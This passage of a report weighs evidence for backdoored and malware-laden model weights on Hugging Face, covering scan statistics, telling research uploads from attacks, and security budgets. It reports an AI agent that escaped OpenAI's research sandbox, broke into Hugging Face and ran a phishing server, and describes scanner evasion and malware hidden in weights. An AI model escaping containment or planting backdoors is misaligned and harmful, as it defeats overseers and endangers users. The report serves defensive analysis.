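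If people who had uploaded malware, or others using the same servers, began publishing models with working triggers, that would be better evidence of a move from malware to weights than a fall in malware on Hugging Face. Malware there could fall because attackers had changed how they delivered it or had left model files altogether. The uploader in the JFrog case changed methods within five hours. The second upload still ran ordinary malware, but ThreatRoundup reports that it avoided the file type in which scanners look for malicious code. In early 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers distributing malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI agent.

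Model weights can also contain malware that isn't a backdoor. Düzgün cites EvilModel, a 2021 study that stored a malicious program in the least significant digits of a model's weights. The program does nothing until other software extracts and runs it, so this is malware carried in a file.

Official warnings take time. On 13 November 2026, the FBI issued an alert about attackers who had been using ARTEX since at least August. ARTEX leaves traces that help investigators, so an alert about a hidden backdoor would probably take longer. Annual reports are slower still. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2026) covers July 2025 to June 2026, so a case discovered in July 2026 might not appear until the next edition. Many official documents list poisoning as a risk without describing a case. An advisory is much stronger evidence if it names an attacker or incident, gives dates and describes what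 investigators recovered.

To confirm that a backdoor harmed a company, investigators have to show that the trigger reached the model and that the model's output caused the loss. Finding a suspicious model at a company that has had a break-in proves neither. Even a confirmed victim isn't proof that anyone intended harm. When Axios reported in July that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, nobody had publicly identified who was running it. According to public accounts summarised by the security company Elastic, the agent had escaped from OpenAI's research sandbox, an isolated system for testing.

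### Why repeated scans are better than anecdotes

The number of reported backdoors depends partly on how many models researchers check. Suppose they check 10,000 models one year and find one backdoor, then check 100,000 the next year and find five. Reports rise fivefold even though the share of checked models with a backdoor has halved. Readers can see this only if the researchers state how many models they checked.

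Düzgün's template scan is a good baseline because it covered every public repository on Hugging Face. But it found only five malicious models, so a second scan could find more by chance. If the site stayed the same size, the second scan would have to find about 15 for the increase to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. That threshold assumes that each upload is independent, but the five models came from only two accounts. If researchers counted uploaders instead, the number would have to rise from two to 10.

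Researchers should use the same test each time, or also run any new test on saved copies of the old uploads. Otherwise, better detection could be mistaken for an increase in attacks. They should also state how they chose the models and how often their detector finds known backdoors.

Repeated scans that find nothing are also useful. Suppose a host repeated the scan from the earlier example every quarter, checking 10,000 different models each time with a detector that finds half of all backdoors. If the share of models with a backdoor stayed steady and a year of scans found none, the upper limit on that share would fall from about 6 in 10,000 after the first scan to about 1.5 in 10,000 by the end of the year.

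### Telling research uploads from attacks

Researchers usually label a backdoored model, give it a harmless planted action and explain the experiment somewhere. An attacker is more likely to imitate a popular release, steal real data and send it to someone else's server. No single clue is enough to tell the two apart, because researchers testing whether people fall for a fake model have a reason to leave off the label, and attackers also run tests, which can be harmless.

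Nine of the 13 repositories in the JFrog case had names beginning with "toktest", so a scan that ignored anything called a test would have skipped most of them. ThreatRoundup reports that the agent's leaked task list showed it was also running a phishing server, which is good evidence of malicious intent despite the names.

A published scan should give separate counts for attacks, research uploads and cases that nobody can classify. A host can remove a dangerous file without deciding why somebody uploaded it. Hosts could let researchers register test models privately before uploading them, which would settle many of the unclear cases quickly.

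### Which signal should change which budget

| Signal | Change in spending |
|---|---|
| One recovered model | Companies spend staff time searching for copies and models derived from it. Hosts pay to scan their most downloaded modified models. |
| A kit that works on a clean model | Hosts fund routine weight scans of new uploads. Companies pay to abliterate official releases themselves instead of using strangers' copies. |
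| Repeated scans that show a rising rate | Companies buy a weight scanner once the rate passes their break-even point. |
| An advisory that names an attacker | Organisations like the attacker's targets pay for specialist testing. Others follow any free advice. |
| A confirmed victim | Companies that use models in the same way recalculate their possible loss and pay for better logs. |

Finding one backdoored model would not justify buying a scanner at every company. In the earlier example, the $40,000 scanner paid for itself at a company with $5 million at stake only if the annual chance of an attack was at least 2.7%. If that company downloaded 50 models a year at random, and every backdoored one led to a successful attack, it would break even if about one model in 1,900 had a backdoor. Düzgün found malicious templates in about one GGUF repository in 45,000, so weight-level backdoors would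 have to be about 24 times as common as that, or about 240 times as common if only one backdoored model in 10 led to a successful attack.

A company that could lose $50 million would break even at one model in 19,000. A company that chooses models from unknown uploaders faces a higher risk than a random downloader. Both have reason to act on weaker signals.

Clean scans can also justify spending less on scanning. With the same detector as before, after one clean scan of 10,000 models, the rate of backdoored models could still be as high as about one in 1,700, just high enough to justify the scanner for the company with $5 million at stake. A second clean scan of 10,000 different models would lower that upper limit to about one in 3,300, and the company could reasonably spend the money on patching instead.
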